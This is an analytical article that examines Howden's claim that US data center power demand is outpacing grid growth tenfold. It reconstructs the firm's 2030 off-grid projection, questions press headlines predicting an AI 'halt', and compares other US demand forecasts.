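# Howden's warning that power shortages could halt the US AI boom by 2030

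## What Howden reported and how to read it

Data centers house computers that run websites, store files and, increasingly, train and run artificial intelligence (AI). They use a lot of electricity, which most US data centers take from the public power grid. In November 2026 the insurance broker Howden reported that the power going to US data centers had grown about ten times as fast as the capacity of the US grid since 2000. On 12 November, TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* put this much more starkly, with a headline about the AI boom coming "to a grinding halt by 2030".

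Howden's figure supports that headline only if three claims hold: data center demand grows faster than the grid, a shortage follows, and the shortage stops AI from growing. Even if the growth figures are right, there may be no shortage, because the grid may have spare capacity or data center operators may build their own power plants. A shortage could also slow AI's growth without stopping it.

### Howden's business

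An insurance broker works out what cover a client needs, negotiates with insurers, and earns a commission or fee on what it places, but carries little of the risk itself. Howden describes itself as one of the ten largest brokers in the world and the third-biggest source of business for the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Howden's *Data centre insurance*, a sales page, advertises policy limits of up to $5 billion. It gives the example of a $1.6 billion insurance programme for a very large data center in the southern United States, though according to a note on the page, some of the experience may have been gained at staff members' previous employers. The products cover a site from the purchase of the land to its eventual sale, against risks such as damage during construction, cyberattacks, pollution, legal challenges to a permit, and revenue lost when a site opens late. Howden's brokers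 also serve power plants and storage with a combined capacity of 275 gigawatts (a gigawatt, or GW, is a billion watts).

The data center insurance market is large and growing. Swiss Re Institute's *Time to build* (2026) estimates that premiums will total $91 billion by 2030, or between $80 billion and $105 billion depending on how much the industry builds. Engineering cover, which is mostly for construction, makes up 20% of that total, compared with 2% of commercial premiums worldwide. S&P Global Ratings forecast about $10 billion in new premiums for 2026 alone, roughly twice what the world's airlines and other aviation businesses pay in a year (Insurance Times, 2026).

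Howden gains when data center owners take risk seriously, and when they build on-site power plants, which also need insurance. But a halt in construction would shrink its market. Howden therefore has a commercial reason to emphasize hazards and complications, but little reason to predict collapse. This doesn't make the growth figures wrong, but it is a reason to want to see how they were calculated.

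The power findings belong to a Howden series called *Insuring the Data Centre Supercycle*. Howden is a broker and can arrange cover for the dangers its research describes. An instalment in September 2026 dealt with weather and war. *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Howden compared the locations of working US data centers with ten years of federal records of severe storms. Tornadoes and hail had struck sites in 155 locations, but 20 of those locations held about 80% of the affected floor space. Data centers in the 20 locations bring in roughly $16 billion a year, according to Howden's analysis of figures from S&P Global's 451 Research. The war section covered the Iranian drone strikes of 1 March 2026 on two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. *Capital markets, ILS well-structured to absorb data centre nat cat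 risks* (Willard, 2026) covers Howden's case for passing some of the disaster risk to investors through insurance-linked securities, which pay a return unless a specified disaster happens.

### The November findings

The public learned of the power instalment through the press. Lisay (2026) covered it on 12 November in *Data center power demand is outpacing the grid tenfold*, written for Insurance Business, a trade magazine that brokers read. Ten days later, Arshad (2026) gave a fuller set of numbers in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, published in Fortune. Since 2000, power to data centers has risen by an average of 19% a year, while US grid capacity has grown by 2% a year. In 2025, data centers took about 5% of grid capacity. Lisay adds that power constraints are lengthening data center construction by up to 72 months.

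These two accounts do not independently confirm the figures, because Arshad's Fortune article links to the Insurance Business article for the Howden analysis. Arshad also gives the growth rates without the yearly data behind them, so some basic points remain unclear, such as which data centers Howden counted.

"Ten times" is rounded up from 9.5, which is 19 divided by 2. The 19 and the 2 are probably rounded too, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 7 to 13. The gap is wide across that range, so the rounding matters little for the argument.

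The choice of period matters more, because an average over 25 years mixes the AI boom with the early internet and with long stretches when little happened. Recent growth has been faster than the average. According to S&P Global (2026), grid power supplied to US data centers rose by 25% in 2025 alone and has nearly tripled since 2020. For most of the period, the grid grew slowly at least partly because few customers were asking for more power, so Howden's 2% figure for the grid doesn't show how fast utilities could build. Lost practice does make it harder for them to speed up, however. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Fortune that after some 25 years of little growth in power demand, utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure".

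### How a data center gets its power

Power plants normally feed high-voltage transmission lines, which run to substations where transformers lower the voltage for local use. A large data center can draw as much power as a city, so its developer has to apply to the local utility for a grid connection (also called interconnection), which includes both the approval and the equipment that let the site draw power. Engineers study whether the nearby lines and the region's plants can handle the extra load when the grid is most strained during the year. If they can't, new lines, substations or plants have to be built first.

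A data center can be in operation within two to three years, but energy infrastructure takes longer to plan and build, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*. According to S&P Global, developers must therefore wait years for a connection in a desirable place, go somewhere less desirable where power comes sooner, or build a power plant at the site, typically one that burns natural gas. These constraints already affect PJM, the grid region that includes Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania, and ERCOT, which covers most of Texas.

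On-site power comes from a plant at or beside the data center. The industry calls it "behind the meter" because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. Some sites with on-site power also have a grid connection, and BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) notes that developers intend many of their gas plants as a stopgap until the site is connected to the grid. Press reports often use "off-grid" for all of these arrangements, though strictly the term fits only a site with no grid connection.

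The "up to 72 months" in Lisay's summary refers to this wait and is an upper limit, not an average. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for building the shell of a data center in most US markets, and four years as the national average wait for power, a figure taken from the property company JLL. JLL's *Data center outlook* instead puts the average wait at more than four years in primary data center markets, which are the crowded ones.

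A four-year wait for power also adds less than four years to a project if the developer applies on the day construction starts, because the wait and the construction overlap. A building that takes two years to construct would open about two years late. TinyFish's *When power availability dictates where you can build*, a technology company's article and not a strong source, gives a range of 24 to 72 months of added time in key markets. That is consistent with this calculation if 24 months is roughly the average case and 72 months the worst. Howden's 72 months looks like the same upper end. A two-year project delayed that long would take about eight years, so one begun in late 2026 would open in late 2034.

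Even the shorter delays would disrupt many projects. Kathryn Burke of Marsh, another insurance firm with an interest in the subject, told Fortune that she expects 50% to 60% of data center projects to take longer than the one to two years developers are counting on. Owners may not be insured against this, because cover for a late opening usually pays out only when physical damage caused the delay, and a late grid connection involves none. This is probably one of the "coverage gaps brokers need to know about" that Lisay's summary mentions.

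### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and other traps

Most figures in this debate are in gigawatts (GW) or terawatt-hours (TWh). A gigawatt is a rate, like a car's speed, and describes how much power a plant can produce or a data center draws at a given moment. A terawatt-hour is an amount of energy, like the distance the car has covered. One gigawatt running for all 8,760 hours of a year comes to 8.76 TWh. The IEA forecasts that all the world's data centers will use around 945 TWh in 2030. Dividing by 8.76 gives an average draw of about 108 GW. The grid has to be ready for more than the average because it must meet the year's peak demand.

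Howden's comparison uses grid capacity, the most that all the plants connected to the grid could produce at once. Actual output is always lower, because solar farms stop at night, some plants are always down for repair, and a spare plant in one state can't supply the next if the lines between them are full. As S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* explains, supply and demand must stay in balance at all times, so what counts for new customers is the supply left over in the most constrained hours, on a summer afternoon or a cold winter morning. Capacity growth of 2% a year is at best a rough guide to that leftover supply. A gigawatt of new solar panels and a gigawatt of new gas turbines add the same amount to capacity but very different amounts to the supply before dawn on a January morning. In most hours of the year, though, many plants stand idle.

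The difference between capacity and energy also helps explain two percentages that look inconsistent. Arshad reports that data centers took about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, and cites a projection by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, that they could use as much as 12% of the country's electricity by 2028. Part of the difference is three years of growth, but the first figure is also a share of capacity, while the second is a share of energy. Suppose a grid has 1,000 GW of capacity and its plants produce 400 GW on average over the year. Data centers that draw a steady 50 GW then take 5% of the capacity and 12.5% of the energy. It would therefore be misleading to subtract one kind of percentage from the other or draw a trend line between them.

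Figures can also differ by about 40% depending on whether they count IT load or total load. IT load is the power that the computers alone draw, while total load adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. In one scenario for 2030, McKinsey's *Powering AI* equates about 84 GW of new IT load with about 120 GW of new total demand. The grid has to supply the total load, and the 451 Research figure of about 64.4 GW of grid power for US data centers in 2025 is on that basis.

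### Ten times as fast, or ten times as much

Insurance Business and Fortune both compared growth rates. Lisay wrote of demand "outpacing grid growth tenfold", and Arshad of power use growing ten times faster than the system that supplies it. TechRadar compared quantities instead, reporting that demand "currently outstrips supply by ten times". This is a different claim, because demand can grow ten times faster than supply without being ten times as large.

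A hypothetical country has 1,000 GW of grid capacity and data centers that draw 50 GW, the same 5% share that Howden gives for the United States. Grid capacity and data center demand both grow for one year at Howden's rates.

| | At the start | One year later | Growth rate | Amount added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data center demand | 50 GW | 59.5 GW | 19% | 9.5 GW |
| Grid capacity | 1,000 GW | 1,020 GW | 2% | 20 GW |

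Data center demand has grown nine and a half times as fast as grid capacity, but it is still less than 6% of that capacity, and the grid has added about twice as many gigawatts as the data centers have. For demand to outstrip supply by ten times, as TechRadar put it, data centers would have to draw 10,000 GW. Howden's own finding that they take 5% of the grid's capacity is enough to rule that out.

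TechRadar wrote of demand exceeding "current capacity", so it seems not to have meant something narrower, such as the number of data centers waiting for power. McKinsey did find a ratio close to TechRadar's in the queue for power. Large customers' requests for grid connections add up to nine times the data center demand that McKinsey expects in 2030 in one of its scenarios. But many of those requests are speculative, and many are duplicates, because developers apply in several places to see which utility offers power first. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how much power data centers will consume.

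The growth gap is a fair reason to worry about the future if both rates continue, but it is not evidence of a tenfold shortage today. When data center demand grows by 19% a year and grid capacity by 2%, data centers' share of that capacity doubles about every four and a half years. In the invented country, the grid's yearly additions exceed the growth in data center demand only while that share is below roughly 10.5%. Above that level, data centers alone would need more new power each year than the grid adds for everybody, and homes, factories and electric cars also need some of it.

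### Where the word "halt" comes from

Neither Lisay nor Arshad reports that Howden predicted a halt. Lisay's headline ends with "new risks follow", as one would expect of an insurance story. The closest Arshad's article comes is a calculation that data centers would need to get up to 58% of their power, roughly 110 GW, from outside the grid to keep to 5% of grid capacity through 2030 at current growth rates. Howden itself considers that level of off-grid power unlikely. The calculation could support an argument that there will be a shortage, but it doesn't cover how a shortage would affect AI.

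TechRadar used "grinding halt" in its headline and "collapse" in its summary, and did not attribute the prediction to Howden in either place or in the opening lines. According to the summary, the collapse would come "if new power sources are not brought online". The headline also describes AI companies paying for gas turbines and small nuclear reactors, which are new power sources.

TechRadar had used similar language before. In June 2026, *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* (Amir, 2026) covered a forecast by the research firm Gartner under the page title "Could data center growth halt by 2030?" Gartner's own wording was milder: grid supply "will be insufficient" for future data center construction. The word "halt" is most likely TechRadar's in the November story too, though only Howden's full text could settle that.

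## How Howden gets from past growth to a shortage in 2030

Howden bases its case for a shortage on the projection that if data centers keep growing at the current rate and stay at 5% of grid capacity, they will need up to 58% of their power, roughly 110 GW, from off the grid by 2030. "Off the grid" probably means all on-site power. Howden doubts that they will get that much, so either their growth would have to slow or their share of grid capacity would have to rise above 5%.

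### Trend extrapolation

Howden's method is trend extrapolation, which means measuring how fast something has grown and assuming that the rate will hold. Growth at a steady percentage compounds, because each year's increase applies to a larger total. At 19% a year, data center demand grows to 2.39 times its starting level in five years (1.19 to the fifth power), while grid capacity growing at 2% a year reaches only 1.10 times its starting level. At these rates, demand doubles in four years and capacity in 35.

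The arithmetic of extending past growth doesn't show how far ahead a projection remains plausible. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, starts from a projection that US data centers for AI alone will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW by 2030. At the same pace they would need 500 GW by 2035, which is more electricity than all American households and businesses now buy in a year, and 5,000 GW by 2040. Horton uses the 2035 figure to argue that AI companies should invest much more in energy now. That is a fair use of it, but the 2040 figure is no basis for planning. Howden's rates also become absurd, though later, with data centers taking up the entire US grid by about 2045.

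Five years is a much shorter period. Many of the data centers that will open by 2028 are probably already under construction, so a projection to 2030 is at least partly about existing projects.

### Reconstructing the 58%

Arshad gives the result of Howden's calculation without the working, so the steps below are a reconstruction.

If 110 GW is 58% of what data centers will need in 2030, they will need about 190 GW in total. At 19% a year, demand grows by a factor of 2.39 in five years, so 190 GW in 2030 implies about 80 GW in 2025. If the grid continues to supply only those 80 GW, the remaining 110 GW has to come from elsewhere.

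If demand grows 2.39-fold and the grid's contribution stays the same, the grid covers 1/2.39 of demand, or 42%, whatever the starting size in gigawatts. The remaining 58% matches Howden's figure, which is the main reason to think the reconstruction is close.

Keeping data centers at 5% of grid capacity doesn't match keeping them at 80 GW, because the grid is growing too. After five years of 2% growth, a 5% share would be 88 GW, and data centers would need 102 GW from elsewhere, or 54% of their power. The table shows both cases, along with the share of the grid that data centers would use without a limit.

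| Year | Total data center demand | Off-grid need if the grid supplies a constant 80 GW | Off-grid need if the grid supplies 5% of its growing capacity | Share of grid capacity with no limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 80 GW | 0 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 2026 | 95 GW | 15 GW (16%) | 14 GW (14%) | 5.8% |
| 2027 | 113 GW | 33 GW (29%) | 30 GW (27%) | 6.8% |
| 2028 | 134 GW | 54 GW (41%) | 50 GW (37%) | 7.9% |
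| 2029 | 159 GW | 80 GW (50%) | 73 GW (46%) | 9.3% |
| 2030 | 190 GW | 110 GW (58%) | 102 GW (54%) | 10.8% |

Howden may have left out the grid's growth, or "up to" may mark the top of a range. The "current" growth rate in the projection may also be higher than the 25-year average of 19%. At a little over 21% a year, the calculation gives 58% even with the grid growing, and data centers start from about 72 GW in 2025 instead of 80. That rate would be reasonable, since Hering and Dlin (2025) reported in October 2025 that 451 Research, S&P Global's data center research group, forecast 22% growth in grid power for data centers that year.

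### Is 80 GW really 5% of the grid?

If 80 GW is 5% of grid capacity, that capacity is 1,600 GW. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, counted only about 1,190 GW at the end of 2023, excluding small installations such as rooftop solar. New plants have probably raised the total to 1,250 to 1,300 GW since then, and 5% of that is 62 to 65 GW.

This range includes 451 Research's figure for 2025, which S&P Global reported in May 2026 as 64.4 GW of grid power. Rosanes reported that Howden had used 451 Research data in September to estimate what data centers in storm-prone locations earn. So 451 Research is probably the source of the power figures too, though the match could be a coincidence.

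But five years of 19% growth would raise 64.4 GW to 154 GW, and with the grid's contribution frozen, the off-grid need would be 89 GW, not 110 GW. So the 5%, the 58% and the 110 GW are not quite consistent on the EIA's count. The version with 21% growth comes closer, since its 72 GW is between 5.5% and 5.8% of capacity, which is at a stretch "about 5%". Howden may also have used a higher measure of capacity. The EIA publishes a second total, based on the manufacturers' ratings of the generators, which is several percent higher than the total based on the summer ratings used above.

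Alternatively, Howden may have taken its 2030 total from 451 Research, which forecasts about 183 GW of grid demand that year. The off-grid part would then be 106 GW, which Howden could have rounded to 110. But this doesn't fit well with Arshad's phrase "at current growth rates", and it would be odd to use the forecast this way, because 451 Research already expects the grid to supply all 183 GW.

Howden's 80 GW must be closer to the most that data centers could draw at once, or to what utilities have to keep ready for them, than to their average consumption. Data centers that drew 80 GW around the clock would use about 700 TWh a year, or 16% of the 4,400 TWh that Morgan Lewis' *2026 US Data Centers and Energy* (2026) cites as expected US generation for 2026. Estimates of actual use are far lower. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* puts it at 366 TWh in 2025, which is 42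 GW on average, and *Data center energy demand forecasted to soar nearly 300% through 2035* (De Chant, 2025) reports a BloombergNEF figure of 40 GW. Howden's measure is sensible to compare with grid capacity, but it makes the company's numbers look about twice as large as estimates of average use.

Howden seems to mean 110 GW on top of what the grid provides. Energy Connects' *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion* cites a forecast by the research firm Wood Mackenzie that *all* US data center capacity may reach 110 GW by 2030. Arshad's sentence could be read the same way, though less naturally, with 110 GW as the total and 58% of it off the grid. But data centers would then have needed only 46 GW in 2025, less than 4% of the grid, which doesn't match Howden's 5%.

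### Has demand grown by 19% a year since 2000?

Growth of 19% a year for 25 years is a 77-fold increase. If data centers drew 64 GW in 2025, they would have drawn a little over 0.8 GW in 2000, about the output of one large power plant.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimates show nothing like this. Two Berkeley Lab studies, from 2016 and 2024, together cover US data center electricity use from 2000 to 2023:

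| Period | Growth over the period | Average growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000–2005 | nearly 90% | about 14% |
| 2005–2010 | 24% | about 4% |
| 2010–2014 | 4% | about 1% |
| 2014–2018 | about 30% | about 7% |
| 2018–2023 | about 130% | about 18% |

Together, these rates amount to roughly a sevenfold increase in 23 years, or about 9% a year. At Howden's 19% a year, the increase over the same period would have been 55-fold. Growth since then can't explain the difference, because consumption would have had to grow about tenfold between 2023 and 2025. A Department of Energy report cited by Buzzell, an engineer at the equipment maker Eaton, describes data center load tripling over a decade, or growing about 12% a year.

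In the early 2010s, people were watching far more video and moving their files to the cloud, yet data centers' electricity use barely rose. Efficiency gains offset the extra traffic, according to *Data Centers & Energy* from GlobeChart, an anonymous statistics site, and Berkeley Lab gives much the same explanation. Operators ran more work on each server, wasted less power on cooling, and moved computing from inefficient office server rooms into large, purpose-built facilities.

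That last change may also explain Howden's 19%. The 451 Research figures in Hering and Dlin's article cover "hyperscale, leased and crypto-mining" data centers. Hyperscale sites are very large ones run by companies such as Amazon and Google, and leased sites rent space to others. Neither category includes a bank's own computer room, and in 2000 most business computing happened in rooms like that. When the bank moves its servers to a leased site, their electricity use appears as new demand in a count like this one, even if the country uses no more electricity than before. If Howden's series has the same scope, much of the growth in its early years came from existing computing moving into the data centers it covers.

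Howden's growth rate may also be too high because of how it was calculated. If Howden started from a list of data centers operating today and sorted them by opening date, the list would leave out all the sites that have closed since 2000, which would make the early totals too small. Or Howden may have averaged the yearly growth rates instead of compounding them. A total that doubles one year and stays the same the next has grown by 50% a year by simple averaging, but only 41% by the correct method, so a few early years of very fast growth could raise the average a lot. The difference in scope seems the most likely explanation, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

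Howden's 19% annual growth rate describes the last 25 years poorly, but this matters less for the projection to 2030 because growth over the last five years or so has been close to that rate. Berkeley Lab's figures give about 18% a year from 2018 to 2023, as data centers went from using 1.9% of US electricity to 4.4%, or about 176 TWh, a figure that The Power Bill's *AI Power Demand and the US Generation Build-Out* (2026) also gives. S&P Global's growth figure for 2025 is higher, at 25%.

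It also matters less because the result isn't very sensitive to the rate. S&P Global's forecast of 728 TWh in 2030 implies growth of about 15% a year, the same rate that the IEA expects worldwide. At that rate, with a 5% share of a growing grid, data centers would need to get 45% of their power elsewhere. At 25% a year, they would need to get 64% elsewhere, and even at the 12% in Buzzell's article, they would need 37%. The gap is large at any plausible growth rate, which suggests that something else is causing it.

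### The grid's 2%

Howden's other rate is better supported. The EIA counted about 810 GW of US generating capacity in 2000. Growth from there to between 1,250 and 1,300 GW in 2025 is a little under 2% a year.

Grid growth is less certain to stay at 2%, because demand is no longer flat and utilities have more reason to build than they have had for a generation. Total US electricity demand grew 0.1% a year in the flat period and has grown 1.7% a year more recently, according to Decarbonisation Technology (2026). S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* forecasts that grid-based electricity consumption will rise by 17% between 2025 and 2030, or about 3% a year.

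But they may not manage it by 2030. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) modelled what would happen if data centers needed more power than in its baseline forecast. Developers added about the same amount of new capacity through 2030 in each case, because so little can be built by then. Existing gas and coal plants supplied 55% to 85% of the extra electricity by running for more of the year.

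Capacity responds slowly to demand, so Howden's 2% may not be far off for the next few years. But a grid whose capacity grows slowly can still deliver much more electricity by running its idle plants, except in the peak hours that limit new connections.

In Howden's projection, building faster would hardly help. If national capacity grew by 4% a year instead of 2%, the share of power that data centers need from off the grid would fall only from 54% to 49%. That is a strange result for a model of a power shortage, and it comes from the 5% share.

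### The 5% limit

Howden assumes data centers can use no more than 5% of grid capacity through 2030, so every 20 GW of new power plants lets them use 1 GW more. To supply all 190 GW within that limit, the United States would need 3,800 GW of grid capacity, about three times what it has.

If 58% of total data center power is generated on site, then so is nearly all of the growth. In the reconstruction, data centers add 110 GW between 2025 and 2030, and 102 to 110 GW of that comes from off the grid. The grid therefore adds at most a GW or two a year for data centers after 2025. By contrast, S&P Global (2026) expected in a June blog post that on-site power would meet about 25% of new data center demand by 2030, with the grid supplying the rest.

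Data centers' share of grid capacity has never been fixed before. On Howden's own rates, it rose nearly fiftyfold, from about 0.1% in 2000 to 5% in 2025, and it kept rising in 2026. Under the 5% limit, grid supply to all US data centers could grow by only about 1.3 GW a year from a base of 64.4 GW. By S&P Global's figures, it grew by almost 13 GW in 2025. In May 2026, S&P Global forecast a 36% rise in Texas that year, to 13.5 GW, an increase of about 3.6 GW in one state. It also expected demand to rise by more than 50% in Ohio and Iowa and to more than double in Indiana. These are forecasts, but they would have to be far too high for the 5% limit to hold even in its first year.

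Without a limit, data centers' share of capacity would rise to about 11% by 2030, and the grid would have room for that in gigawatts alone. Starting from 1,290 GW, growth of 2% a year adds about 134 GW by 2030, while data centers that start from 64.4 GW and grow by 19% a year need an extra 89 GW. That leaves 45 GW for every other new use. The real margin is even tighter because much of the new capacity is solar, and it could easily turn into a shortage in crowded regions. Still, data centers would not have to find 110 GW on their own.

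Arshad doesn't give Howden's reason for choosing 5%. The best argument for some limit is probably political. On 3 November 2026, voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and they have a grievance about cost as well as land use. In a *Nature Energy* study that Arshad cites, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimate that data center growth on four US grids led to $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs in 2025, and that the data centers paid $3.12 billion of that, or 38%. If other customers keep paying most of the bill, regulators could well decide to ration connections, but they would have no particular reason to stop at the 2025 share. A town that votes against a data center usually doesn't want one with its own gas plant either, so this opposition reduces the number of data centers instead of moving them off the grid.

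It is also possible that Howden did not mean the limit as a prediction. An insurance broker might ask how much on-site power data centers would need to put no more strain on the grid than they do today, and 58% is a reasonable answer. It gives a sense of scale and shows clients and insurers that on-site plants could become a large business. Howden's remark that such a level is unlikely fits this reading. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the 110 GW as power that data centers will need and fail to get.

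### Growth that the grid has already supplied

Howden's 19% describes power that data centers received, so the grid and on-site plants must have supplied it. By Howden's figures, data center power grew about ten times as fast as the grid for 25 years, and the grid kept up because data centers used a small share of the total. Their share is larger now, but the growth gap alone can't be evidence of a shortage, because the same gap existed in all the years without one.

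Past growth in data centers' electricity use has also been a poor guide to later growth. Projecting Berkeley Lab's growth rate for 2000 to 2005 forward to 2014 would have given about 170 TWh, but data centers used 70 TWh at most because they became more efficient. Projecting the slow growth of 2010 to 2014 forward to 2023 would have given less than 80 TWh, but the real figure was 176 TWh because of AI. Both projections would have been wrong by more than a factor of two over nine years. A five-year projection has less time to go wrong, but lowering the annual growth rate from 19% to 15% still cuts the 2030 figure from 190 GW to 160 GW.

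Howden's calculation shows that if demand keeps growing by about 19% a year, then by 2030 data centers will have to take roughly twice their present share of grid capacity, build more on-site power than Howden thinks likely, or do some of both. Otherwise demand can't grow that fast, and some of the planned data centers will open late or not at all. In the extreme case, with the 5% limit in force and no new on-site power, data centers' supply would grow by only 2% a year, as fast as the grid. That is the closest Howden's numbers come to TechRadar's "grinding halt", and it would require utilities to stop doing in 2026 what they did on a record scale in 2025.

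## Other forecasts of US data center demand

Howden's implied total of about 190 GW in 2030 comes from extending a trend. Most other forecasters start from something they can count, such as the chips that manufacturers expect to sell, or the data centers that developers have announced and the grid connections they have requested. In July, Nathalie Limandibhratha of the energy research firm BloombergNEF said that published estimates of US data center capacity in 2030 span a range of about 100 GW (Utility Dive, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*, 2026). Much of that range exists because forecasters count different things. Howden's total is near the top of the range, but its growth rate of 19% a year is slightly below the rates in most recent US forecasts.

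### Forecasts from chip sales

A forecaster who starts from chips multiplies the number that manufacturers will sell by the power each one draws, then adds power for the rest of the server, cooling and electrical losses. The forecaster also estimates how many chips will go to the United States and when older ones will retire. For example, a million new chips in US data centers, each drawing 1.5 kW including its share of the server, would add 1.5 GW of IT load, or about 2.1 GW in total if cooling and losses add 40%.

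This approach suits the AI boom because AI servers cause most of the growth. Gartner (2026) expects data centers' yearly electricity use worldwide to rise by 255 TWh between 2025 and 2027. AI servers account for 163 TWh of the increase, cooling and other infrastructure for 84 TWh, and conventional servers for only 7 TWh.

Chip-based forecasts tend to be too high, because a chip needs a building and a power supply before anyone can use it. In July 2026, BloombergNEF used a forecast of AI chip sales to calculate an upper bound. If nothing else limited growth, the world would add 325 GW of data center capacity between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW in the United States. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) gives several reasons the real number could be lower. Companies may buy fewer chips than expected or send more of them abroad. They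 may also replace old chips sooner, and a replacement adds only the difference in power between the new chip and the old one. The calculation also leaves out conventional servers, which lowers the estimate.

Utility Dive treats the 207 GW as total US demand in 2033, while BloombergNEF describes it as capacity added since 2023. BloombergNEF's description fits its other figures better. Its main forecast is 63 GW lower, at 144 GW. If growth is steady between its published figures for 2030 and 2035, that forecast reaches a total of about 160 GW in 2033, so the 144 GW makes sense only as capacity added since 2023.

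### Forecasts from lists of projects

Other forecasters keep lists of data centers that are operating, under construction or announced, and estimate which ones will open and when. BloombergNEF's base-case forecast includes only development it considers likely. In that forecast, US installed capacity grows from just over 47 GW at the end of 2025 to 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035.

Because this method relies on a list of projects, it can miss growth from projects that nobody has announced yet. BloombergNEF had expected the Texas grid region ERCOT to have 7.4 GW of data centers by the end of 2025, but now estimates 8.9 GW. Nationally, installed capacity was 16% above BloombergNEF's forecast.

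Many projects on the list may also never open, and past cancellation rates may be a poor guide to how many. Of the 100 largest projects announced in the United States, 52 belong to companies that have never built a data center. Those 52 total 87 GW, more than the capacity of all data centers now operating, by BloombergNEF's count. Experienced developers are also planning much larger projects than they have completed before. In late 2025, the median project among the 100 largest was 8.7 times the size of the biggest one its developer had completed, up from 2.1 times in early 2015.

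BloombergNEF's forecast for 2030 looks less secure than its forecast for 2035, because a delay of a year or two would affect it much more. BloombergNEF says that the four hyperscalers it tracks (Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon) take 5.3 years to develop a data center, including the work before construction, and that other developers take 8.4 years. At that pace, a project begun in early 2026 would open in 2031 at the earliest. Yet BloombergNEF raised its 2030 forecast by 52% in July, mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW since December. Some of those projects were probably well advanced before they were announced, and BloombergNEF says that development is getting faster.

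### Forecasts from connection requests

Utilities can also forecast demand from the connection requests they receive, but this method exaggerates the most. McKinsey found that requests were nine times its own forecast. It expects about 120 GW of new demand by 2030, so the requests would total about 1,080 GW, more than four-fifths of the generating capacity of the whole US grid. If McKinsey compared the requests with IT load instead, the total would be about 760 GW.

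When waits are long, it is sensible for developers to file duplicate applications. If a developer applies to five utilities for a single 1 GW data center, the utilities together count 5 GW of demand. Other applicants are small developers that never intend to run a data center. They secure land and a place in the queue, then try to sell the project to a company with the money to build it. If several of them are hoping for the same buyer, the same computing demand appears in the queue under several names, and a utility would have trouble spotting the overlap.

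Even for real projects, operators can request more power than they will use. They fill data centers with servers gradually, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that they often start with a larger grid connection than they need.

Charging for a place in the queue removes many of these requests. After the utility AEP Ohio introduced special terms for very large customers, its queue fell 81%, from 30 GW to 5.64 GW, according to McKinsey. Some of the missing 24 GW may have been real projects that developers took to other states. The remaining requests may still exceed what will be built. Nationally, McKinsey found that contracted and high-confidence requests alone were about twice its forecast. If the same is true of AEP Ohio's remaining requests, only 2.8 GW will be built, or about 9% of the original 30 GW.

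The nine-to-one ratio depends on McKinsey's forecast of 120 GW of new demand as well as on the queue. If new demand turns out to be 180 GW, the ratio falls to six to one, which would still make the queue a poor forecast. But Howden's projection doesn't use connection requests, so their inflation is not an argument against it.

### Forecasts for the United States

The forecast closest to Howden's comes from 451 Research, which is probably also where Howden got its data. In April 2026, 451 Research predicted that US data centers would need 183.2 GW of grid power in 2030, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). That is 119 GW more than the 64.4 GW they took in 2025, or 2.8 times as much. The forecast excludes on-site power, which S&P Global expects to meet a quarter of new demand. If it does, and the grid supplies the other three-quarters,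 total demand will be about 223 GW, well above Howden's 190 GW. This is a rough estimate because the two S&P Global figures may not come from the same model.

Chris Taylor, who runs the battery developer GridStor and would benefit from high demand, told S&P Global he would "take the under on the estimate" but called even the low end "shockingly large".

The other 451 Research forecast, from 366 TWh in 2025 to 728 TWh in 2030, looks much lower but is probably older. S&P Global writes that demand "will reach" 366 TWh in 2025, so the forecast seems to date from that year or earlier. In June 2025, 451 Research expected 58 GW for 2025 and 117.1 GW for 2030. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, the terawatt-hours average 42 GW in 2025 and 83 GW in 2030, or 72% and 71% of those figures. The close match suggests that the terawatt-hours and the June 2025 gigawatts come from the same forecast. If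 so, the 728 TWh is out of date. Applying the same 71% to the new figure of 183.2 GW gives about 1,140 TWh.

The 728 TWh figure may also have been low when it was new. Hering and Dlin report a low-end 451 Research forecast of 755 TWh in 2030 for all of North America, and the US share of that would be close to 728 TWh.

McKinsey has three scenarios, which differ little before 2030 because the spending plans and many of the projects are already public. It projects that IT load will grow by about 27% a year to 121 GW in 2030. This figure is easy to confuse with the 120 GW of new total demand in the same article, which includes cooling and losses. About 84 GW of the 121 GW is new, so data centers must have had about 37 GW of IT load in 2025. If cooling and losses add to the old load in the same proportion as to the new, total demand in 2030 is about 173 GW. Bank of America's analysts expect a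 similar increase of roughly 125 GW over five years, according to Utility Dive.

Berkeley Lab's projection that data centers could use up to 12% of US electricity by 2028 dates from 2024. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that works with utilities, published a newer range in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026). It used state-level data on existing, planned and half-built data centers to construct low, medium and high scenarios, in which data centers use 9% to 17% of US electricity in 2030, up from 4% to 5% today. If their share grows by the same percentage each year, from 4.5% in 2025 to 17% in 2030, it will be about 10% in 2028. Berkeley Lab's 12% would therefore be above EPRI's high scenario, although EPRI's forecasts are 60% higher than its previous ones.

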